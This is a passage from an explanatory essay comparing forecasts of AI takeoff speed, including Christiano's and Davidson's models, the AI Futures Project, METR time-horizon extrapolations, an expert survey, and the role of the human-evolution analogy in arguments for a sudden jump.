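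The rise from 1 to 26 per cent in six months still fits the gradual but fast change that Christiano expects. In 2022 he predicted more specifically that by the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar systems will be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other fields. It would be evidence against his view if a company's research doubled in speed while its models earned little elsewhere.

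### What current forecasts rest on

Recent forecasts mostly extend trends in what AI can do. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives less than a year after AI matches the best human programmers. In an April 2026 update, the project estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

In a September 2026 paper, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and more than 20 other researchers mention tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028. A simple calculation gives a similar date. In spring 2026, METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Six doublings from 16 hours would bring it to about 1,000 hours, or half a year of full-time work, and at four months each they would take until spring 2028. This calculation does not rely on evolution, but it does assume that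 the trend will continue far beyond METR's present tasks and that succeeding half the time is good enough.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?* quotes an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that there is at least a 60 per cent chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Clark says he came to this view reluctantly, after looking at publicly available information.

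The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and got much later dates. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median forecaster with an outstanding record expects it in 2047. The survey's definition of AGI is demanding, since AI has to outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical job.

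These are dates rather than takeoff speeds. But if AI could automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks by 2030 and not all of them until 2050, takeoff in Davidson's sense would last 20 years. He gives only a 10 per cent chance to a slower takeoff. Anyone who accepts both the expert median and the recent trends in AI therefore has to explain why automating the remaining tasks would take so long.

| Forecast | Main evidence | What changes if the evolution analogy fails |
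|---|---|---|
| Hanson's growth modes | Past growth of population and output | Almost nothing, since two of the three speed-ups remain |
| Davidson's model | AI scaling, investment and economic models | The gap widens slightly, and a sudden jump becomes less likely |
| AI Futures Project | Time horizons and AI's effect on research | Little, unless the analogy shaped its judgement of later stages |
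| Hinton, Bengio and colleagues | Extrapolated trends in AI ability | Nothing in the extrapolation itself |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Judgements of a panel | Unknown, since members may use any argument they like |
| Yudkowsky's sudden takeoff | Human evolution and earlier technological leaps | He loses his main example of a small change with very broad effects |

Davidson's estimate of the chance of a sudden jump shows how much the analogy can matter even in a forecast built mostly on trends. He tentatively gives a 6 per cent chance that AI will gain more than ten years of progress at once around the human level. Mostly because his model can't represent such a jump, he added about ten percentage points to its probability of a takeoff shorter than a year.

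Davidson also considered a version of the human example designed to get around Christiano's reply. In this version, evolution selects for speed all along. It produces cheetahs and falcons, and then, by a freak coincidence, humans, who run slowly but go on to build cars and rockets. Speed jumps even though it was the target throughout. Davidson answered that he would be only two or three times as likely to see such evidence if a new technique could suddenly transform AI. He added that this scenario is hypothetical, that it would be a single case even if it had happened, and that AI research differs from evolution in important ways.

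In the earlier bound from Bayes' rule, a factor of two or three corresponds to a p between a third and a half. If Davidson's 6 per cent probability of a sudden jump already includes that factor, removing it would lower the probability to 2 or 3 per cent but would hardly change his median of three years.

The Astral Codex Ten discussion objects that a better kind of AI need not appear as a narrow gap. It might need less computation than existing systems, and someone could discover it at any point on the curve, including today. Davidson grants that he hasn't modelled this. For anyone who thinks such a discovery is likely, growth rates and gaps matter little to the speed of takeoff. The case for a sudden takeoff then depends on whether the human example, or anything else, makes the discovery probable.
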